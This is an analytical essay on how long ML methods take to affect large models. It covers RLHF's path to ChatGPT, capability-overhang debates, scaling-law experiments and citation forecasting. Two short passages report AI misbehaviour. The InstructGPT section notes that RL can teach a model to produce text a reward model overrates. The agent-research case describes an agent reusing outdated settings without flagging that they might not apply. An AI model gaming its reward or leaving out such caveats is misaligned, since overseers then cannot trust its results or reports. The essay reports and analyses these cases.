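| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 or V3 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what attention has to store | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 |

Across all 36 methods, the median delay calculated this way is between 1.1 and 2.3 years, and individual delays range from zero to more than ten years. The lower limits are probably more accurate for basic components such as the Transformer, because each Llama model built on the one before.

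Recombination best explains the longest delay, that of warp specialization, a general technique for programming graphics processors. It is three years older than the Transformer, so its inventors can't have had Transformers in mind, and it had no effect on language models until engineers in a different field found a use for it. Byte-pair encoding also came from another field, machine translation, but much of its apparent delay is because Meta had no Llama models before 2023.

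Scale matters more for methods that spread training over many chips, such as ZeRO. They don't help a model that fits comfortably on one chip, but some method of this kind is necessary to train one that doesn't fit. The 2019 ZeRO paper gave its target as models with a trillion parameters, so the work was deliberately ahead of demand.

The shortest delays mostly reflect when companies publish. Three methods have a delay of zero because Meta or DeepSeek first described them in the report on the model that used them. The companies must have used these methods in training before the reports came out, so the capability effect came before publication.

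### Why the median is hard to interpret

The catalogue includes only methods that reached large models, so its median delay doesn't show how long a typical published method takes. The delay for a method that nobody has adopted is still growing. If more than half of all published methods never reach a large model, the overall median delay is infinite, however quickly the others spread.

The age of the model families also distorts the figures, because a method can't be used in a family that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's GPT-2 used the Transformer architecture in 2019, two years after the architecture appeared, but the Llama family only began in 2023. Of the 24 methods that Barnett lists for Llama 3, 18 are older than the first LLaMA model, so the calculation exaggerates their delays. The other six took at most 15 months. This doesn't show that methods now spread faster, because Llama 3 came out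 17 months after LLaMA, and a method published between the two couldn't have had a longer delay than that.

Closed models are missing, and their developers may have adopted many of these methods earlier. Developers also tend to cite their own work, as Barnett points out. Five of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, so their delays are short.

The results also depend on which paper counts as the origin of a method. Barnett dates DeepSeek's mixture of experts from January 2024, when DeepSeek published its own version. This gives a delay of less than a year, although the underlying idea dates from 1991. He acknowledges that his approach ignores the earlier research a paper builds on. The median delay would be longer if he had dated every method from its earliest precursor, but many of those precursors would have been of little use to anyone building a large model.

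### What the methods cost to develop

Barnett estimated the compute behind each method by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Among papers that used a significant amount, the total grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The hardware's capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Because performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, researchers must also have been spending more.

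The compute used in experiments varies widely between papers. The experiments for byte-pair encoding used 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in 2015. In April 2024, a paper on training models to predict several words at once used 3.85 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than the roughly 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

Nine of the 36 methods needed negligible FLOP. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them by timing a few training steps, without training a full model to see whether its predictions get worse. The test may still require many chips. One of the nine methods divides a model among processors, and its developers tested it on hardware with the capacity of about 480 H100s, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s. A university group could have come up with this method but would not have had the hardware to test it.

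Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He found that about half the methods would have fit within the compute used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s, and concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically. For delays, this suggests that inventing a method often takes little compute, while the later tests needed to convince a developer to use it in an expensive training run may take more. Barnett's totals mostly leave out those tests.

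Fill-in-the-middle is an exception because the catalogue also lists a later test. The experiments in the original paper, published in July 2022, used 6.55 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek published a test of the method 23 months later that used 8.64 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a third more than the original experiments. It described V3 six months after that.

Compute for developing methods has also grown more slowly than training budgets. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, and compute for experiments grows 2.53-fold, the ratio between them grows by about 60% a year. Researchers would then have to extrapolate further from their experiments to predict how a method will perform in the largest models.

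### Learning what people prefer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a video game the score can serve as one, but nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people compare examples of behaviour. They hoped this would help with the safety problem of systems that pursue a badly specified goal.

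Their system learned in a loop. A simulated robot or game player tried something, and a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The player then trained to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which produced new behaviour to compare. The reward model assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

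P = e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>B</sub></sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the predicted rewards, added up over each clip. If R<sub>A</sub> is 2 and R<sub>B</sub> is 1, the model expects the person to choose A 73% of the time. If people choose B more often than that, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. With between 30 minutes and five hours of people's work, the system learned most of the standard tasks without seeing the true score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Other researchers had used learning from comparisons on simpler problems for several years before Christiano and colleagues, and the formula comes from a 1952 statistical model. The approach began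 to work with large neural networks in 2017.

### From robots to ChatGPT

Researchers first improved reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes adding examples of expert play, which helped with games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that a colleague at OpenAI had tried the method on LSTM language models in mid-2017, but the results did not justify a bigger attempt. An OpenAI team completed a first project with better language models in 2019 and used RLHF to train models to summarise text in 2020.

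Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a much wider range of requests. They turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to instructions, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This data set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. The team trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.
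3. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made responses with a high predicted reward more likely.

In the last step, the model could learn to write strange text that the reward model overrates. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model:

reward − β · ln(p<sub>new</sub> / p<sub>old</sub>)

Here p<sub>new</sub> and p<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the response, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a response becomes 100 times more likely, the penalty subtracts 4.6β from its reward, so training makes a change that large only if the predicted reward rises by more than 4.6β.

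Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of this preference, since 73% of the time they chose InstructGPT over a model that had only learned to imitate the contractors. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

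The same training, however, made the model worse on standard academic tests of reading comprehension, translation and common sense. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still lagged on translation and some reading tests. A researcher who relied on these benchmarks would have reported a small loss of capability from a method that customers found very useful. The benchmarks hardly covered open-ended writing or brainstorming, which together made up about 57% of what customers asked for.

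Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every model size. On a test of truthfulness, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This suggests that some of the benefits need a more capable base model, but OpenAI trained only three sizes, which is too few to show clearly how the benefit depends on size or where a threshold lies.

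OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the 2017 paper:

| Interval | Approximate length | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper to first completed language-model project (2019) | 2 years | Base models were too weak |
| First project to summarisation (2020) | 1 year | Engineering and collecting comparisons |
| Summarisation to InstructGPT paper (March 2022) | 1 to 2 years | Lack of realistic instructions; adapting the method to a product |
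| InstructGPT paper to ChatGPT (November 2022) | 8 months | Product design and release decisions |

The division is approximate, but it separates a late effect from late development. In 2017, nobody could have found the gain, since no language model was good enough. GPT-3 was good enough by mid-2020, and a well-funded group could then have started collecting rankings. Plain instructions were still scarce, though, because people rarely sent them to GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first ones. Later, the team could collect requests from customers who were trying early versions of InstructGPT that had learned only by imitation, so those customers were using a partly improved model before the 2022 paper appeared.

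*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still presents imitation followed by RLHF as the two steps that turn a base model into an assistant.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano led the OpenAI team for part of this period, and in January 2023 he defended the work against criticism that it had made AI more dangerous by making it more profitable. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little commercially and that fine-tuning on good examples was almost as effective. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, other people would have had stronger reasons to develop it. He guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by only days.

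On this view, without the safety researchers, a company would have released a chatbot trained by imitation at about the same time, and someone would have added reinforcement learning once it became worthwhile.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. Anthropic was the only other company that had built the necessary training system, and its founders and staff largely came from the same OpenAI group. The critic thought that without RLHF, a chatbot would have been much harder to keep from saying offensive things, and the rush of investment would have come later.

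Christiano replied that the public had reacted mainly to a free and convenient chat interface, and to two years of progress that most people hadn't noticed. Comparing two OpenAI models partly tests this claim. The company trained text-davinci-002 by imitating responses that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano judged that the improvement between them was real but modest. One commenter found the models built with reinforcement learning clearly better at conversation, while others warned that the two might also differ in their pre-training data.

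The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. He cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next-best method had produced a product he considered unfit to sell. But another commenter pointed out that Bing repeated itself in ways that other models trained by imitation did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

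The disagreement narrowed when Christiano and the critic put numbers on it. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and thought the extra money might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the full effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately to companies trying to build human-level AI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. All of these figures are guesses, and RLHF was only one of the causes of ChatGPT's launch.

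The InstructGPT results give each side some support. A 73% preference over imitation is too large to call the alternatives equivalent, at least for the imitation method that OpenAI tested. But the extra training was cheap and the method had been public since 2017, so competitors could have copied it quickly once they saw a reason to. Almost nobody did in the two years after GPT-3 appeared, which suggests that companies can overlook a cheap improvement for a long time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes this point more generally, noting that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and that they faced little market pressure.

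### Does a small head start grow?

The same essay claims that even a slight acceleration can have large consequences, because progress compounds. A commenter objected that ordinary exponential growth doesn't work this way. Let capabilities C grow in proportion to their current level:

dC/dt = kC

If capability C grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that multiplies C by m once makes every later level arrive earlier by ln m / k. For example, if capability doubles every year and RLHF adds 5%, each later level arrives about 26 days earlier, whether it would otherwise have taken two years or twenty, even though the absolute difference in capability keeps growing.

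One of the essay's defenders answered that $2 billion invested early at 20% annual growth becomes far more than $2 billion in ten years. It would become $12.4 billion, but the comparison measures money, and safety researchers mainly care how much time they have left.

The essay's claim would hold if progress were faster than exponential. Another commenter mentioned hyperbolic growth, in which

dC/dt = kC<sup>2</sup>

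and capabilities would become infinite after 1/(kC) years. A 5% jump shortens whatever time remains by about 4.8%. With ten years left, it saves nearly six months, and with two years left, about five weeks. An early discovery then matters more than a late one of the same size. This could happen if better AI attracts investment or speeds up AI research strongly enough, but the essay gives no evidence that it does. Without such evidence, the best estimate of the acceleration is the time that somebody else would have needed to make the same discovery.

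### The case against leaving capability unused

Christiano also argued that withholding RLHF could itself be harmful. If base models improve while nobody knows how to make them useful, people will underestimate what these models can do. When somebody eventually finds the missing method, capabilities will rise abruptly, leaving people less time to react. Safety researchers call this unused potential a capability overhang.

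Suppose base models double in capability every year from a level of 1 in 2020, and RLHF makes any model four times as useful. If developers adopt RLHF in 2022, usefulness jumps from 4 to 16. If they discover it only in 2026, usefulness jumps from 64 to 256. Usefulness reaches 256 in 2026 either way, but in the second case people have had less experience with useful systems and get a much larger shock. Christiano also expects most of the valuable safety research to come when researchers can study models that are close to dangerous, so he would rather they saw such models' behaviour early.

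The example assumes that base models improve at the same rate in both histories. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that using up an overhang is not clearly different from discovering new capabilities. A useful chatbot earns money and attracts researchers, which makes the next base model arrive sooner. If extra investment after 2022 made base models twice as capable by 2026, their usefulness would be 512 instead of 256. The shock would be smaller, but the dangerous systems would arrive earlier. The essay adds that nobody can say in advance which methods are safe to combine with which models.

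A commenter on the essay argued that closing an overhang early is clearly a good idea only if somebody would almost certainly close it later anyway and closing it early doesn't lead to more investment or new insights. RLHF plausibly met the first condition but probably failed the second, given how much money followed ChatGPT. Closing the overhang early therefore meant a smaller shock but less time, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much safety researchers accomplish with the better models.

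In the discussion of his essay, Christiano said the objection he found most persuasive was that the safety benefits of RLHF also had to wait for larger models. Researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that worked with smaller models. He had developed RLHF partly as a foundation for more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of these methods did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected them to become interesting with one of its smaller versions and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size.

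## Detecting scale effects with small experiments

Christiano had to guess how large a model his safety methods would need, but researchers with a new architecture or optimizer can train small models of several sizes and extrapolate. A group with a few graphics processors could in principle learn before publication whether its method will matter to companies with millions of times more compute, but a careless test can suggest a scale effect that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

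### How the test works

A comparison at one size can't show a trend, so the group has to compare two scaling laws:

1. Train models with the old method and the new one at four or more sizes, on the same data, with training budgets as far apart as the group can afford.
2. Tune both methods separately at every size. This means trying many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts, and keeping the best result. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, is one of them.
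3. Fit a scaling law to each method's best results at the smaller sizes, and check whether it predicts the result at the largest size.
4. Compare the exponents. If the new method has the larger one, calculate the crossover point and give a range for it.

The researcher can estimate the range with a bootstrap. This means randomly reassigning the deviations of the measured errors from the fitted curves to make many artificial data sets, then refitting both laws to each one. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) describes a test of this kind on two designs for models that handle images as well as text. The test gives the uncertainty of each exponent, of the difference between the exponents, and of the extrapolated crossover.

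### How a small error moves the crossover

Fitted curves are most accurate in the middle of the data, so it helps to rewrite the crossover formula around that point. Let C<sub>m</sub> be the middle budget, r the new method's reducible error there divided by the old method's, and Δ the new exponent minus the old one. Then

C\* = C<sub>m</sub> · r<sup>1/Δ</sup>

Suppose the experiments centre on 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, where the new method's reducible error is 5% higher. The frontier is at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and grows by a factor of 4.1 a year.

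| Difference in exponents, Δ | Crossover (FLOP) | Years until the frontier reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | already past |
| 0.010 | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | already past |
| 0.005 | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | already past |
| 0.002 | 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5.9 |
| 0 | none | never |

If the group estimates Δ at 0.010 with a standard error of 0.005, the 95% range runs from about 0 to 0.020. The crossover could then be at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a scale the group might be able to reach itself, or there might be no crossover.

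Random errors of only about 1% in the measured reducible errors are enough to produce a standard error that large when there are four sizes, each with four times the budget of the one before. Adding two larger sizes in the same progression would halve the standard error, but each run at the new top size would need 16 times the budget of a run at the old top size.

The floor L<sub>0</sub> causes more trouble, because nobody can measure it directly. Suppose the old method's error above the true floor falls from 1.00 to 0.65 as compute rises from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which gives an exponent of 0.094. If the fit puts the floor 0.1 too high, the two errors become 0.90 and 0.55, and the exponent appears to be 0.107. This mistake is larger than the difference the group is trying to measure. It mostly cancels if the group fits both methods with the same floor, in which case the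 estimated difference changes only from 0.010 to 0.011.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that changing the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. Bootstrapping the small runs would not reveal this.

### Scaling laws in models with 4 million parameters

Whether a group with modest compute can run the test depends on how small the models can be. Many researchers have concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this unreliability to poor tuning rather than model size. They trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, and a run at the smallest size took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

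They fitted their laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the research, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. The smallest models took about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP each and the largest about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The law had separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

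L = L<sub>0</sub> + A/N<sup>s</sup> + B/D<sup>t</sup>

At each size, the team drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters and kept the best result. The number of combinations mattered more than anything else they varied:

| Combinations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
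| 256 | Accurate on the larger models |

Other choices refined the law but were not needed to recognise it. Six ways of counting parameters gave similar results. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions at 268 million parameters by 98%.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable error, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. Sixteen tries raise those chances to 73% and 99.5%.

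Lourie and colleagues also derived how fast random search approaches the best result. If γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, the expected shortfall after M tries is roughly proportional to M<sup>−2/γ</sup>. A hundred tries when two hyperparameters matter get about as close to the best result as 14 tries when only one matters, or 858 when three do. In the team's models, γ fell to one as size increased. They recommend many runs at the smallest size and a few at the largest, with most of the compute still going to the largest. They have not yet tested this plan.

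A group that makes the same modest number of tries at every size will therefore tend to undertune its smallest models most, which can look like a scale effect. If poor tuning raises the reducible error of the smallest of four models by 2%, the fitted exponent rises by about 0.004, because the curve seems to fall faster. If the new method is harder to tune than the old one, it will look bad in small models and seem to catch up in larger ones, as it would if a real crossover were ahead.

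The final test extrapolated only modestly. Its 268-million-parameter models used about 64 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit, while GPT-3 used about 20,000 times as much as these test models. When the team fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of the floor varied greatly. The team warns that extrapolating losses compounds small errors, and that researchers can't simply choose the method with the lowest predicted final error.

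### The position of the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where a Transformer should normalise its signals, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The 2017 design normalised them after each main operation (post-norm). Current models normalise them before (pre-norm), a change that also helped in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. A 2019 study still found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text, and most researchers accepted pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

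The team trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 combinations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. A run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million, so the whole experiment took about 4.6 times the compute of one run with a billion parameters.

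The researchers checked whether the search had come close to the best settings, whether tuning became easier with size, whether models with equal prediction error had similar abilities, and whether the scaling laws predicted results at the largest size. Pre-norm was better than post-norm over the range of sizes they tested. Post-norm also did worse on the tuning checks, and even at 134 million parameters many of its runs clustered around a poor result.

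The long-run forecast depended on whether the team assumed that the two designs shared a floor. With separate floors, the curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm, at sizes larger than any the team had tested, while with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. A shared floor is more plausible for two designs trained on the same text, but the team couldn't tell from the measurements alone which forecast was right. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the laws were most reliable.

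This was the right answer, but they knew it in advance. Pre-norm was also already ahead within the range they measured, so the case doesn't resolve Gundlach and colleagues' worry that small experiments may miss a method that is still behind.

### Why a ranking can survive a bad forecast

To rank two methods at a given budget, a researcher needs only the sign of the difference between them. In the invented example, the new method is better at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if Δ is above 0.003. With an estimate of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.005, the chance of that is about 92% if the errors are normally distributed and the power laws hold that far. The group can be fairly confident that frontier developers would benefit, although it can't tell whether the crossover is at 10<sup>18</sup> or 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since the new method's reducible error at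 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be 3% lower if Δ is 0.005 and 24% lower if Δ is 0.020.

Errors that affect both methods, such as a wrong floor, also tend to cancel in a comparison, but they directly distort a forecast of either method's performance.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models correctly show which collection of training text will be better for a larger model. The team trained 1,050 models, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections. The average score on ten multiple-choice tests at 150 million parameters identified the better of two collections at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws, which can predict changes in the order of the collections as models grow, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than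 ranking the collections at a single small size.

Some of the wrong rankings probably matter little. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that a ranking is more likely to change when the scores are close or the test is noisy, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. Training settings also affect the ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025), drawing on more than 20,000 training runs, reports that small models trained at standard learning rates ranked collections of text in only roughly the same order as large models did, with a correlation below 0.75. At much lower learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92.

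An 80% success rate is useful to a developer choosing among many options, but less reassuring to a safety researcher who wants to rule out a capability externality. The 20% of errors would include any method that overtakes its rival only in large models.

### Rankings that reversed

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found such reversals between models of quite similar size. They studied how often to repeat scarce text during training. This text had 100 million word fragments and always made up 80% of the training data, with general web text as the rest, so more repetition also meant longer training.

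On text from Wikipedia, 36 passes gave a lower error than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but a higher error at 80 million. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower error than 8 at 50 million parameters, but a higher error at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, two experiments with six random starts each compared 8 passes with 16, and 8 gave the lower error in all 12 comparisons, by about half a nat (a unit of prediction error). The model trained for 8 passes therefore gave the correct next fragment of text about 1.7 times as much probability on average, after half as much training.

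Wang and Kanamori model the error at each size as the sum of two effects. More training lowers it, while repeated exposure to the same text raises it, and the harmful effect grows faster with model size. A reversal depends on how fast each option's error changes with size, so more precise measurements on one small model show how large the current advantage is but don't reveal a coming reversal.

Measurements at several sizes did help. For collections of medical and legal text, the pair used models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to narrow seven repetition counts to three before training anything larger. The shortlists included the best of the seven counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss at the largest size by 0.85 nats on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text. Exact predictions were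 less reliable. For Proof-Pile-2, a curve fitted to the smallest models predicted that 4 passes would be best at 520 million parameters, but 8 was better.

These reversals don't contradict Lourie and colleagues, who limit their claims to changes in the model and expect choices about data to need other techniques. But rankings of model changes can also reverse. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) reports that the ranking of optimizers changes with scale, the amount of text per parameter and the amount of tuning.

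### An agent that carried its settings forward

The same problem affects AI systems that do research. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had a language model design an image classifier over about ten weeks. The agent changed one thing at a time, kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it otherwise. It began with a small model on CIFAR-10, a set of images in 10 categories, and later moved to a larger model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three of its decisions turned out to be wrong for the second task:

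| Decision | 5.8 million parameters, 10 categories | 22 million parameters, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Train on blends of two images (mixup) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Discourage full confidence in one label (label smoothing) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stop skipping layers at random (drop-path removal) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The agent reused its old settings on the new task without mentioning that they might no longer apply. It retested them only after a person told it to retune.

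The case is weak evidence about model size because the data changed at the same time. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two reversals to the larger number of categories and only the third to the model's capacity. They observed a single run of one agent, and some of the differences are tiny. A difference of 0.13 percentage points is 13 of the 10,000 images in the standard CIFAR-10 test set. The case is better evidence about the research process. A rule that keeps whatever currently works has no step for rechecking old decisions when conditions change, and the agent didn't add one. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each decision was tested and repeating the most important tests when those conditions change.

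*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes another automated system that caught a similar problem while improving the post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target stayed flat. The system stopped relying on the internal score and began looking for changes that might lower it but improve the external result. However, it had an external result to compare against, and a group that can only train small models does not.

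### From prediction error to useful ability

Even a perfect forecast of a larger model's prediction error would not establish what the model could do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), an earlier paper co-written by two members of the normalisation team, re-examined 46 tests of ability and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. All-or-nothing scoring can explain some of the jumps, but not the declines.

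The data came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which proposed a law for average performance and left individual tests to future work. The two papers are compatible because irregularities in single tests can partly cancel out in an average. But the average is of little use to someone worried about one dangerous ability.

The choice of text for measuring prediction error can also change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, researchers compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured error on C4, but the order reversed when they measured error on computer code. Results also differed between research groups, with scores on one common-sense test rising and falling in one group's models but improving smoothly in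 another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho caution that their evidence comes from two earlier projects and current methods, and that better measurement might make more tests predictable.

The problem is smaller for someone comparing two architectures on the same training data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their prediction errors are equal, even if their designs differ. In the normalisation experiments, pre-norm and post-norm models also fell on the same curve on several tests. If this holds in larger models, a method that halves the compute needed to reach every level of error also halves the compute needed for every ability that depends on error. With compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, each of those abilities would arrive about six months earlier, though nobody could predict when any particular one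 would appear.

Researchers can sometimes learn about a particular ability from small models by scoring them differently. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a small model gave to the right answer, rather than whether it chose that answer. On five tests, including two of programming, this correctly predicted the ranking of more than 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters, using 0.01% of the larger models' compute. Results on other tests, such as one of social reasoning, remained hard to predict at every size.

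None of these comparisons would have detected the value of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting, because neither method works by lowering a base model's prediction error.

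## What can be predicted when a result is published

Small experiments can show how a method's effect on prediction error changes with scale. An author deciding whether to publish also has to predict whether the result will ever have a capability effect, what will delay that effect, and when it will come. An author can predict one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose an author thinks a new training method has a 10% chance of ever mattering. If it does matter, there is a 60% chance that it is only waiting for larger training runs, which have an 80% chance of arriving within five years. Otherwise it needs some unrelated method, which has a 30% chance of turning up by then. The chance of an effect within five years is

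0.10 × (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.06

or 6%. The author may have measured slopes and studied compute trends to get the 80%, but the 10% is a guess. If it should have been 2% or 30%, the answer becomes 1.2% or 18%, and better measurements of the slope won't help.

### What an author knows about each cause

If a gain depends on scale, the author can measure how it changes with model size and look up how fast training budgets have grown. That growth may not continue, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that power, capital or slower economic growth may constrain compute in future. If a method needs a more capable base model, the author can measure how often current models get the component steps right. The author can then estimate roughly when the method will work if accuracy rises smoothly, but would have little warning of a sudden rise.

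When a complement is missing, the author can often name it. If it is a chip with a delivery date, the effect can't arrive before that date. An unsolved research problem gives no date, but the author knows what news to watch for. People usually go wrong by overlooking a second missing complement until the first one arrives.

Recombination with other work is much harder to predict, because the author doesn't know what that work will be. Olsson's team could hardly have predicted that their study of induction heads would help someone design a state space model, even though it offered easy tests of a valuable ability. Such features make it more likely that somebody will find a use for a result, but they are almost no help in predicting when.

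How well an author can predict commercial delays depends partly on where they work. Anyone can work out what a method costs today and apply a range of price trends to estimate its future cost. But release plans are private, so a university author can only guess at them, while an author at a frontier developer may know that the next model already uses the method.

### Forecasts from early citations

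Bibliometricians have the longest record of forecasting the influence of research, because citations are easy to count. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, assumed that a paper's chance of getting another citation depends on how many it already has, how far its novelty has faded, and how strongly researchers respond to it. This gives a formula for its total citations after time t:

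c(t) = m · (e<sup>λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)</sup> − 1)

In the formula, m is fixed at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The other three numbers differ for each paper: λ sets the eventual number of citations, μ how soon they come, and σ how spread out they are over time. The team fitted these numbers to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the range the formula predicted.

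*Comment on “Quantifying long-term scientific impact”* (2014) reports a replication of that paper's formula for forecasting citations. Fitting the formula produced absurd parameters for 14.75% of papers, including values of λ above 10. A λ of 10 implies about 660,000 citations over a paper's lifetime. Overall, the formula did worse than using a paper's short-term citations as the forecast.

For late effects, the shape of the curve is a bigger problem than the fit. Φ rises only once, so the formula cannot account for an outside event that revives a paper. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge this and give two examples. Older superconductivity papers became popular again after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, and Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs became popular four decades after publication, when network science emerged. In both cases something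 new made the old work useful, as happens when a complement or a partner arrives.

Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers for 50 years and sorted them by the shape of their citation curves. One group of 374 papers rose late, receiving only 7% of their citations in the first two years, yet about 60% of the group ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample. After two years, their citation counts were similar to those of the other papers. Even with ten years of data, the best model's predictions of this group's 50-year totals were off by about 40% on average. The sample also included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, so it excluded true "sleeping beauties", which go almost uncited for years before they attract attention.

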